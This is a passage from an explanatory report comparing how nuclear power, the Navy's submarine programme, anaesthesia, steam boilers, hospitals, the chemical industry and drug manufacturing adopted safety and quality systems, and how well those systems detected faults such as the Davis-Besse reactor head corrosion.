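Plants encourage staff to report almost anything, and a large plant can collect thousands of reports a year. Since 1978, federal law has prohibited employers from punishing nuclear workers who report safety problems, and workers can take a concern directly to the NRC.

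This system is much fuller than the 1970 rule strictly requires. But it can lead staff to write thousands of reports, and the managers who have to close them can deal sensibly with each one without noticing that several describe the same fault.

### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In 2002 that happened at Davis-Besse, where the relief valve had stuck in 1977. The NRC regarded the plant as a good performer. It had a corrective action programme, a programme for boric acid leaks, and inspectors from the NRC and the institute.

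A reactor's lid, called the vessel head, is a dome of ordinary steel more than six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining. Dozens of tubes, or nozzles, pass through it to carry the control rods. At Davis-Besse one nozzle cracked, probably in the early 1990s, and borated water began to seep onto the hot steel. The water evaporated and left acid behind, which slowly dissolved the steel.

Workers recorded many of the signs:

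| What people saw | What they did about it |
|---|---|
| Boric acid on the head during shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000 | Removed some of it, blamed leaking flanges higher up, and restarted the reactor |
| Acid deposits clogging the building's air coolers from about 1998 | Cleaned the coolers again and again |
| Rust clogging the filters of radiation monitors from 1999 | Changed the filters more often, eventually every day or two |
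| Poor access for inspecting and cleaning the head, which engineers had proposed to improve in 1990 | Postponed the work repeatedly |
| Red-brown deposits, a sign of corroding steel, in 2000 | Wrote condition reports and closed them without finding the source |

Each response dealt with a symptom. Cleaning the filters and coolers let the plant keep running, just as a drug plant can discard each bad batch and keep the faulty dryer. Someone who had considered the rust in the filters and the deposits on the head together might have asked where so much iron was coming from, but different people were handling the two problems.

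Warnings also came from outside. In 1991, French operators found a leaking nozzle at the Bugey plant and later replaced many of their reactor heads. American companies considered the risk low and kept theirs. In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found a more dangerous kind of crack. That August, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify a delay.

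FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to keep the plant running until its planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close it sooner, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. In a document quoted by NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, the NRC accepted that the added risk could exceed the normal guidelines but judged that it would not be undue. The staff were estimating the risk from cracked nozzles, and neither they nor the company's managers knew about the hole.

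Workers found the damage almost by accident in early March, when the cracked nozzle moved while they were repairing it. Solid steel would have held it in place. They cleared away the deposits and found a cavity about the size of a football. At its deepest point, only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was left to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly, and the plant's emergency systems would have had to prevent a meltdown. Analysts working for the NRC later estimated that the lining could have burst after another two to 13 months of operation. NIRS cites the lower figure and calls the potential accident far worse than Three Mile Island, a comparison that assumes the emergency systems would also have failed.

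FirstEnergy's investigators concluded that managers had focused on production and done the minimum that the regulations required. The plant stayed closed for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC about inspections at the plant. The NRC's internal review found that its staff, the company and the industry had all failed to follow up on what they already knew from other plants.

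Davis-Besse is an awkward case for anyone who measures a quality system by its reports. People had reported the evidence there for about six years, so the problem was not the lack of reporting that worried aviation's investigators in 1974. But no one put the reports together and was willing to keep the reactor shut until the question had an answer, and confidential peer inspection did not supply such a person either.

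### Counting the intervals

| Step | Counting from | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix B, June 1970 | Zion hearings, 1968 | About 2 years |
| INPO, December 1979 | Davis-Besse valve failure, September 1977 | About 2¼ years |
| INPO, December 1979 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Just over 8 months |
| Change of leaders at Peach Bottom, early 1988 | INPO's founding | About 8 years |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators, May 1989 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 3 years |
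| Definition of safety culture, 1991 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | About 5 years |
| Discovery of the Davis-Besse cavity, March 2002 | Deposits seen on the head, 1996 | About 6 years |
| Discovery of the Davis-Besse cavity, March 2002 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Almost 23 years |

American nuclear power had its first rule in 1956 and its requirement for a whole quality system, Appendix B, in 1970. The usual interval, from a triggering harm to the rule, is hard to measure here because no disaster at a commercial plant came before either date. An accident at an Army reactor in Idaho killed three workers in January 1961, nine and a half years before Appendix B, but the documents from 1968 and 1969 point to the Zion hearings and to faults in construction. A regulator can therefore require a whole quality system before a major accident, though in this case it helped that defence and space contractors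 had already tested most of the parts.

Effective detection of problems came much later. 1994 is a reasonable date for the first good evidence of it, 24 years after the requirement. Rees's book, published that year, documents inspectors finding badly run plants before they had accidents, and reactors' performance figures had improved by then. Davis-Besse is a reason to treat even this date with caution.

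### What the 2025–2026 overhaul changes

Appendix B has stayed in force with little change for 56 years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and on 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a rule of more than 550 pages on reactor licensing and oversight. The proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would keep Appendix B and add an alternative called Appendix T. In its press release, the NRC (2026) describes the part on quality assurance as an optional framework that matches international practice.

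Companies had complained that Appendix B was inflexible, did not explicitly cover software, and was unfamiliar to suppliers outside the nuclear industry. Appendix T would replace its eighteen criteria with eleven, based on ISO 19443, the nuclear version of ISO 9001. It would explicitly require a quality management system. Companies would match the strictness of their controls to the importance of each part, and would have to improve the system continuously as well as correct faults. Corrective action, management reviews and independent assessments would remain.

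Only repeat builds would qualify. An applicant would have to name a plant of the same design that had already operated, show that its own changes did not affect the design, classification or manufacture of the parts covered, and submit its procedures. In return, the NRC might stop inspecting the suppliers, arguing that it will already have checked the design and manufacturing methods at the first plant.

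This would remove one cause of the failures of the 1980s, since the design would be complete before construction began. It would do less about another cause, managers' lack of nuclear experience, because a company that has never built a reactor can choose a proven design and the three conditions do not require its managers to have that experience. A proven design also does not guarantee that a supplier has made a particular part properly, which was the problem at Oyster Creek. The plant's owner would still have to audit its suppliers, so quality would depend more on the owner's own management system.

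The proposal is not yet law. The public could comment until 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commissioners would probably review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October, the agency finalised its first major reactor rule under Trump's order. The rule dealt with test data from government demonstration reactors (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*).

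In a separate decision that already affects operating plants, the commissioners voted on 25 March 2026 to scale back the inspection programme. Together with earlier cuts and proposed changes to security inspections, this reduces routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency's reason is that plants have performed better since the current programme began in 2000.

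One of the inspections that the NRC reduced examines how well plants find and fix their own problems. A team of four used to visit every two years. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that inspectors had made more findings under this procedure than under any other. The staff had proposed moving the team's work into smaller annual checks, but the commissioners kept the team visit. The NRC ordered a smaller team every three years and limited its work to corrective action programmes. Obadina and Siwy's slides, *Inspection Procedure Changes*, describe this as a reduction from four areas to one. The procedure that the NRC issued on 1 September 2026 allows 64 to 81 hours for each visit. Its overall objectives still include the use of lessons from other plants and the quality of internal audits,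 so inspectors will have to cover those mainly through their other work.

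## Why did some sectors move in months and others take decades?

Most of the quick steps were narrow ones that a single body could take on its own authority, while the slow ones required many companies to change how they managed their work. The table compares the main dates for drugs, aviation and nuclear power.

| | Drug manufacturing | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering harm | Winthrop tablets, December 1940 | TWA flight 514, December 1974 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 |
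| First rule | June 1963 | 1926 | 1956 |
| System requirement | September 2006 (advisory) | January 2015 | June 1970 |
| Working detection | Not yet shown for the industry | 1976 | 1994 |
| Harm to first rule | 22½ years | Rule came about 48 years earlier | Rule came about 23 years earlier |
| Harm to system requirement | Almost 66 years | 40 years | Requirement came almost 9 years earlier |
| Harm to working detection | Almost 86 years so far | Less than 2 years | About 15 years |
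| First rule to system requirement | 43 years | Almost 90 years | 14 years |

The dates of the rules come from official documents, but several other entries in the table are judgements. The biggest is the choice of triggering harm. For drugs, the table counts from the Winthrop poisoning, not the thalidomide scandal. For aviation and nuclear power, no single disaster clearly led to the first rule, so the table uses the later accident that led to new ways of finding errors. If the 1978 drug rules count as a whole quality system, the gap between first rule and system requirement is 15 years instead of 43. The dates for working detection are also judgements, and the aviation date covers only NASA's reporting system.

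All three sectors made some changes quickly, such as the FDA's sulfathiazole controls, NASA's reporting system and the nuclear utilities' institute, so calling a whole sector fast or slow is misleading. Five other cases help to explain why some changes took longer than others.

### The Navy after the loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people on board. The commander of the Atlantic Fleet ordered an inquiry that night, according to the Naval Submarine League, and the Navy immediately limited how deep its other submarines could dive. In June it created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. On 20 December, just over eight months after the loss, it issued the criteria for certifying submarines.

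*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress by the officer whose office set the programme's technical requirements, describes the likely cause of Thresher's sinking. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, as long as this did not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard, which suggests that Thresher went to sea with more than 400 bad joints. At least one probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted out electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by using compressed air to empty the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

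In this case sampling had worked, since the tests had revealed a common fault. But nobody had to resolve it before the submarine sailed.

SUBSAFE's only purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and let it surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Workers must produce signed evidence, such as weld records and test results, that they met the requirements for every part that matters to this purpose. Without the evidence, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work was. Anyone who later opens a certified system for repairs must record what they disturbed and show that they restored it. Boeing's workers did not make this kind of record when they opened the door plug in 2023.

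Three offices take part in certifying a submarine. One manages the submarine's cost and schedule, another sets the technical standards, and the third runs SUBSAFE and its audits. Any of them can stop the process until the others resolve its concern. Auditors examine both individual submarines and the organisations that build and repair them, including the Navy's headquarters.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. From 1963 to Sullivan's testimony in 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. The difference is too large to be luck, but the earlier period includes much more primitive submarines, so SUBSAFE can't explain all of the improvement.

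The programme also took a long time to mature. The Navy changed the criteria 37 times before collecting them in a manual in 1974. In the mid-1980s, a new independent safety office found discrepancies through its audits, and senior engineers concluded that past success had made people complacent. Staff had started to treat standards as goals. Detection probably began to work at this point, more than 20 years after Thresher sank, because the auditors found the decline before it sank a submarine.

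The Navy could start quickly because it owned every submarine, wrote the rules and signed the shipbuilders' contracts. It did not need a new law or the agreement of competing companies.

### Anaesthetists and their insurers

No single organisation controlled anaesthesia in America, and no regulation specified how anaesthetists should monitor a patient. From the mid-1970s, they faced a growing number of expensive malpractice lawsuits. Many of the accidents were similar. For example, a doctor put a breathing tube into the patient's gullet instead of the windpipe, or a ventilator came loose, and nobody noticed in time. At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, anaesthetists made up 3% of the medical faculty but accounted for more than 12% of insurance payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). John Eichhorn chaired the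 committee that wrote Harvard's response.

The hospitals' insurer, CRICO, prompted that response. At the time, insurers usually dealt with malpractice costs by fighting claims in court and lobbying for limits on payouts. CRICO's director of loss prevention, James Holzer, instead asked the heads of anaesthesia to prevent the injuries. Jeffrey Cooper, who also served on the committee, recalls in PSQH's *Letter To The Editor* that Eichhorn gained access to the files of closed malpractice claims. The committee concluded from them that the most important common problem was a failure to monitor the patient adequately. The claims files were especially useful because the United States had no satisfactory system for reporting anaesthesia accidents, as APSF's *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology* noted in 1986. (APSF is the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.)

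The committee deliberately kept its 1985 standards modest, mostly requiring what careful anaesthetists already did, such as staying in the room and checking blood pressure regularly. It left out the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through the skin, because it expected some influential older doctors to object. Cooper says this omission almost caused a rift. The approach seems to have worked, since *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reported that the expected resistance did not appear.

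In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted similar national standards, and in 1989 it added pulse oximetry to them. Both groups used the word "standards" rather than "guidelines" for its legal force. A doctor who wilfully ignored a standard and injured a patient could expect to lose the lawsuit.

Insurers also rewarded anaesthetists who followed monitoring standards. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, describes premium discounts of 15% to 20% in Massachusetts for those who followed the ASA standards and used pulse oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors. A Texas insurer introduced a 6% discount in 1987 and had raised it to 25% by 1990. An insurer in Louisiana made oximeters compulsory. Even so, APSF's *Good News and Bad News on Safety* reported that certain anaesthetists used no monitoring instruments at all and often left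 patients alone on a ventilator.

The evidence that the standards saved lives is weaker than their reputation suggests. Eichhorn found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia among more than a million Harvard cases between 1976 and 1988, and only one happened after the hospitals adopted the standards. But Islam and Auerbach's *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* notes that this difference was not statistically significant. It also describes a randomised trial of 20,802 surgical patients in which pulse oximetry revealed more episodes of low oxygen but did not measurably reduce deaths or complications. The accidents were so rare that even a trial of this size could have missed a real benefit.

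Eichhorn considers insurance prices better evidence. Premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991, and because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, this is a good reason to think that claims fell. However, Turpin notes that premiums were also falling for other doctors in some places, and anaesthetists were getting safer drugs and better training at the same time.

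The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted monitoring standards a little over a year after Harvard did, but about a decade after the lawsuits began to multiply. The standards were only a first step toward a full quality system, because they specified how doctors should monitor patients but did not require hospitals to investigate what went wrong.

### Ninety years of boiler explosions

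Boilers exploded often and in public, yet effective rules were slow to follow. In 1824 the steamboat Aetna blew up in New York harbour, killing 13 people, and a bill in the House of Representatives failed. In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor near Memphis killed about 60. Another bill failed, but the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people working on the rivers knew of it. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists other obstacles: boat owners objected, people disagreed about causes, and many in Congress doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property.

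Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Inspectors' only income was the $5 that a boat's owner paid them per visit, and the law did not specify what an inspection should involve. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

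In 1852 Congress replaced this arrangement for passenger boats with a federal inspection service, paid for by the government. Inspectors licensed engineers and tested every boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested whether these laws worked. They estimated explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 and looked for a drop after each law, allowing for the existing trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, the explosion rate averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. The drop was not statistically significant when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the start date instead, which makes it more likely that the law itself was responsible.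 But travel had been getting safer for decades as builders improved pumps and gauges, so part of the improvement did not need a law.

Boilers on land had no comparable federal rules. Even at sea and on the rivers, a disaster did not always lead to action. In April 1865 the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,500 people. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), says that the country was preoccupied with the aftermath of the Civil War and took little interest in investigating.

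Private insurers did more. In 1855, after a disastrous explosion the year before, British factory owners founded an association to inspect boilers. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* gives 1859 as the date of the first company to add insurance to such inspections. The American firm Hartford Steam Boiler followed in 1866, on the theory that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and the insurer a reason to inspect properly.

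More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the United States during the 1880s. About 100,000 were in use by 1890, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year. Although a boiler exploded somewhere in the country every couple of days, an owner with one boiler could reasonably expect to go a whole career without an explosion. This helps explain why individual owners were not persuaded to pay for safety, even though explosions were easy to count.

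In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state legislature endorsed a short set of rules, and ASME wrote a national code, dated 1914. It was published in 1915, ten years after Brockton, 50 years after the boiler explosion on the steamboat Sultana and about 91 years after the one on the steamboat Aetna. Some manufacturers and railway managers opposed the code, and one boiler engineer accused ASME of underhand dealings. States could turn the code into law, and ASME says 49 have now adopted parts of it.

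### Hospitals since *To Err Is Human*

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. It described anaesthesia as an exception to medicine's weak safety record. Other areas of hospital care have been harder to change.

*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) measured harm in 2018. Reviewers searched the records of 2,809 randomly chosen admissions at 11 Massachusetts hospitals for signs of harm, and clinicians then checked what they found. Patients were harmed by their care in 23.6% of admissions, according to Agarwala (2023), *Summary of "The Safety of Inpatient Health Care"*. The harm was preventable in 6.8% of all admissions, and both preventable and serious in 1%.

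These figures do not show whether hospitals have become safer. An earlier Harvard study found harm in only 3.7% of admissions, but it used narrower criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare. Hospital-acquired infections have decreased. Drug-related harm was the most common kind in 2018, but Today's Hospitalist notes that hospitals do not routinely measure it. *One in four hospital patients suffers adverse events* (Southwick, 2023) points out that many hospitals also rely on voluntary reports, so they miss some of the harm. If outside researchers have to search records to find out how often patients are hurt, it is still too early, 27 years after 1999, to give hospitals as a group a date for working detection.

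Anaesthetists worked in many of the same buildings as other clinicians and under the same laws, so the rest of medicine was probably slower because of the nature of its work. An anaesthetist watches one patient continuously, and a dangerous fall in oxygen is visible within minutes. On a ward, the effects of a wrong dose can take days to appear and may look like the patient's illness. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists may all have handled the drug by then, so no single profession can solve the problem by writing a standard for itself.

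### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989, nearly five years after the leak, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Versions of it already existed abroad, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had one, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

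Every member of the American association had to join the programme, which had ten principles and six codes. The codes covered subjects such as pollution, the safety of chemical processes and emergency planning. They listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody from outside had to check the results. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the main study.

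This arrangement encourages free riding, a weakness Cunningham (1994) had already identified in *Policing Pollution*. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on preventing leaks and save its industry $5 million in lost public trust. A company with 30% of the industry's business gains $1.5 million, so it has a good reason to act alone. A company with 5% gains only $250,000, so it does better by letting others pay, and it can still join the programme and benefit from the programme's reputation.

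In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme improved faster than other chemical companies. They used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. Their data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and about 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the factories.

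A pound of one chemical can do far more damage than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A factory's total for the year was

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆,

where e is the number of pounds released and w is the weight. The weight is one divided by the size of spill, in pounds, that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so releasing a pound of arsenic counts as much as releasing 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

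They then estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally release in its part of the industry that year. The gap between actual and expected releases showed whether the factory was unusually dirty for its type. They combined the results for each company's factories into a company score, and the yearly change in that score showed whether the company was improving relative to its peers. They compared members with non-members, allowing for differences in size, public visibility, dependence on chemicals and how dirty the company was to begin with.

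Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. Once in the programme, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxic releases fell by nearly half over the period, so members did become cleaner, but at about the same rate as before the programme. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

The evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. When King and Lenox ran a stricter test, comparing each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends heavily on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than other companies did, or made the easiest cuts before the study began. The study also measured routine pollution rather than the risk of accidents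 like Bhopal, which are too rare for this kind of comparison.

Unlike Responsible Care, the nuclear industry's institute had inspectors who saw the work for themselves, an insurer that charged more for badly rated plants and, most importantly, a regulator that could shut a plant down. King and Lenox write that the institute twice showed its assessments to the NRC. Nuclear utilities were also fewer, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety did not risk losing customers to a cheaper rival.

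The chemical industry later moved in the same direction. An industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders verify. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox helped bring about the change. Their results cover only the programme as it was before the change.

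### Which explanations fit the cases?

Writers offer several explanations for why some industries move quickly. Each fits at least one case and fails to fit another.

| Proposed driver | A case that supports it | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster | The Navy created SUBSAFE within about two months of losing Thresher | The Sultana killed more than 1,500 people and little changed |
| Power to stop operations | Any of three Navy offices can halt a submarine's certification | The NRC could have closed Davis-Besse earlier but agreed to wait |
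| Shared fate among firms | Nuclear utilities founded their institute in just over eight months | Chemical companies shared a bad reputation, but members did not improve faster |
| Insurance and liability | CRICO prompted Harvard's monitoring standards | Insurers inspected boilers for almost 50 years before the ASME code |
| Customers who can see quality | Hospitals cannot see which drug plants are better run, and better systems spread slowly | Patients could not judge anaesthesia either, but it changed quickly |
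| Failures frequent enough to measure | NASA received 1,464 aviation reports in three months and could act on them | Preventable harm is common in hospitals, but many do not count it reliably |
| Protected reporting | NASA learned of hazards that pilots had hidden from the FAA | Anaesthetists relied on insurance claims because they had no good reporting system |
| A single owner | The Navy could order changes across its whole submarine fleet | NASA ran every space shuttle and lost a second one 17 years after the first |

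Disasters are the most popular explanation. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that governments act when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, someone has a solution ready, and the political mood is favourable. A disaster can draw attention to a problem and make the political mood more favourable. Thomas Birkland later found that American policymakers reacted differently to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, partly because only some of these hazards had an organised group of experts ready to promote a remedy.

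A disaster seems to speed adoption most when the industry already has a workable proposal. Steamboat safety bills failed after the explosions of 1824 and 1830, but when the Moselle exploded in April 1838, the Senate had already passed one, so the House had a bill to consider. In aviation, people had discussed a national reporting system since 1958, and United had tried its own before TWA 514 crashed.

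Disasters also draw attention to dramatic deaths, which are not always the best guide to risk. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, a reference article, says that boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before that law. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply about 390 deaths on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined, so the higher number may include other waters or be exaggerated. Either way, steamboats were already much safer when Congress passed its effective law, as the explosion rate per mile travelled had fallen by more than half since the mid-1830s.

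Insurance and the power to stop operations both let someone outside the team doing the work check it and impose consequences if it is poor. SUBSAFE's certifiers, malpractice insurers, and the nuclear institute backed by the NRC could all do this. The inspector under the 1838 steamboat law, however, depended on the owner's fee, and Responsible Care had no outside inspector. This is the most consistent pattern in these cases, but such oversight is not enough on its own, since the NRC had both inspectors and legal power at Davis-Besse.

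Liability can also discourage safety measures. It pushed anaesthetists to adopt monitors, but it made airlines wary of collecting data that a plaintiff might use in court. The effects may have differed because careful doctors can cite a monitoring standard in their defence, while a plaintiff can use an airline's database of known hazards as evidence against it.

Frequent failures speed up adoption only if the person who can fix them sees enough of them. CRICO saw the claims from nine hospitals together, whereas an individual anaesthetist might never have had a serious accident. Protected reporting matters most when only the person who made a mistake knows about it and can conceal it, as a pilot can after beginning a descent too early. It matters less for accidents that cannot be concealed, such as a boiler explosion in a shoe factory.

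### Why these cases cannot prove a cause

Most of these industries are in the history because they eventually adopted better systems. That makes it very hard to tell which driver mattered.

Suppose that 160 of 200 industries have had a disaster and 40 have not, and that a quarter of each group adopts a quality system within ten years. Disasters then make no difference to adoption. But the adopters include 40 industries with a disaster and only 10 without, so a historian who studies only the adopters finds that 80% of them had a disaster first. To learn whether disasters matter, the historian would also need to count the 120 industries that had a disaster and did not adopt a system. These are harder to find because historians rarely write about reforms that did not happen.

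The eight sectors compared here are also too few to separate the effects of the eight drivers. A standard statistical model with a baseline and one effect for each driver would have nine unknowns and only eight observations, so it could fit the dates perfectly without identifying the causes. The drivers also tend to occur together. The Navy, for example, had a disaster, a single owner and the power to stop operations, and there is no otherwise similar organization with only one of these to compare it with.

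The cases are also not independent. The nuclear institute recruited from the Navy's reactor programme, and the Navy uses the loss of the shuttle Challenger in its annual training. If one sector copies another, counting both successes partly counts the same evidence twice.

The steamboat and chemical studies are more informative because each has a comparison, but they are about whether a particular measure worked, not why an industry took so long to adopt it. To explain the delay, researchers would need the dates of disasters and rules in a large sample of industries, chosen without regard to whether they reformed.

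## Did the systems find errors earlier, or mainly produce paperwork?

By the late 1980s, a running American reactor was about half as likely to shut down unexpectedly as it had been before the Three Mile Island accident. This drop is some of the best statistical evidence that an industry's efforts to find and fix its faults worked. Flying also became much safer, but most of the measured improvement came before US airlines were required to have safety management systems. In drug manufacturing, researchers have linked better quality practices to more reliable deliveries, but not to fewer quality problems.

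### Why more reports can be good news

The number of errors an organisation reports is the number it makes multiplied by the share it detects. Suppose a plant makes 100 errors a year and detects 10% of them, so it reports 10. A better system then cuts errors to 80 and raises the share detected to 50%, so the plant reports 40. Reports have quadrupled, although the plant makes fewer errors and misses 40 instead of 90. Reports can also fall while errors rise. If managers start punishing people who report errors, errors could rise to 150 while detection falls to 4%, and the plant would report only six.

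Some measures avoid this trap, though each has its own weakness.

| Measure | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known faults that the organisation found itself | Finding more faults internally improves the score | It leaves out faults that nobody has found |
| Time from fault to discovery | It shows directly whether people find faults sooner | A new system may uncover old faults at first, which raises the average |
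| Share of deliberately planted faults that staff find | The tester knows the true number | Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Overlap between two independent searches | It gives an estimate of the total number of faults | Both teams may miss the same difficult faults |
| Events that nobody can hide, such as crashes | The count does not depend on anyone's willingness to report | They may be so rare that luck dominates |

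In the two-search method, two teams look for faults separately. For example, the first team finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all faults. Its 40 faults would then imply a total of about 100. The teams have found 58 different faults between them, so about 42 remain.

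Researchers studying drugs, aviation and nuclear power have rarely had data like this. They have mostly relied on inspection results, managers' ratings of their own plants, and accidents.

### Drug plants

Inspection results depend on how well the inspector looks for problems, even though they seem more objective than a plant's own reports. The FDA gave two business professors, Jeffrey Macher and Jackson Nickerson, 13 years of records covering more than 38,000 inspections. According to the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing, 783 investigators carried out these inspections at about 3,700 plants. The main statistical analysis, in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson), uses 14,162 good manufacturing practice inspections from 1990 to 2003.

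Some FDA investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to give an inspection the agency's most serious result, "official action indicated", and others were 20% less likely. These figures are adjusted for differences in the plants' products, technology and history. An investigator who had done ten inspections in the past year was 20 percentage points more likely to reach this result than one who had done five. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were also more likely to reach it, while those who had taken a course on active ingredients were less likely.

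A plant's inspection record depends partly on which investigator visited. If recorded violations fall across the industry, plants may have improved or investigators may be out of practice. According to FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance*, more than 90% of inspections find acceptable compliance, so the results are also too coarse to separate adequate plants from excellent ones.

Macher and colleagues also found that inspections prompted by a new or changed process were more likely to end badly than routine ones. Manufacturers and FDA investigators told them that inconsistent inspections made companies wary of changing a process that an earlier investigator had accepted. This gives a plant another reason, besides the need for approval, to keep a faulty dryer.

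The FDA paid for a survey of drug plants around the world to test whether plants with good practices also get good results. *Benchmarking the Quality Practices of Global Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Fellows, Friedli and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 208 plants that volunteered. Each plant rated itself from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as training staff in risk management. It also supplied 13 performance figures, which the researchers combined into scores for delivery, quality, maintenance and people.

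Only five of the 18 practices had a significant positive correlation with any of the four scores, and in every case it was the delivery score. The five were:

- using control charts
- managing risk formally
- keeping spare parts for machines that could hold up production
- keeping the workplace in order
- checking whether corrective and preventive action had worked

The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.22, and even the highest accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how plants ranked on delivery. Plants strong in at least four of the five practices had an average delivery score of 54.7, compared with 42.0 for the rest. But Fellows and colleagues used the same data to decide what counted as "strong" for each practice, which tends to exaggerate such gaps. They also tested 18 practices against four scores, and chance alone would make three or four of those 72 correlations look significant.

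The lack of any link with the quality score is harder to interpret. The score includes the share of batches a plant rejects, how often the same deviation recurs and how long investigations take. A plant that gets better at catching faults may reject more batches, so its score could stay the same or even fall. Fellows and colleagues warn that it is too early to dismiss the other 13 practices.

VanDuyse's University of Georgia master's thesis, *ICH Q10 Impact Determination* (2021), compared plants before and after the FDA published Q10, the international guideline on quality systems, in 2009. It used 358 questionnaires, completed between 2003 and 2018, in which plants again rated themselves from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.30 before 2009 and 3.41 from 2009 onwards. The journal version, *ICH Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System Guidance* (VanDuyse, Fulford and Bartlett, 2021), concludes that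 Q10 had a positive impact.

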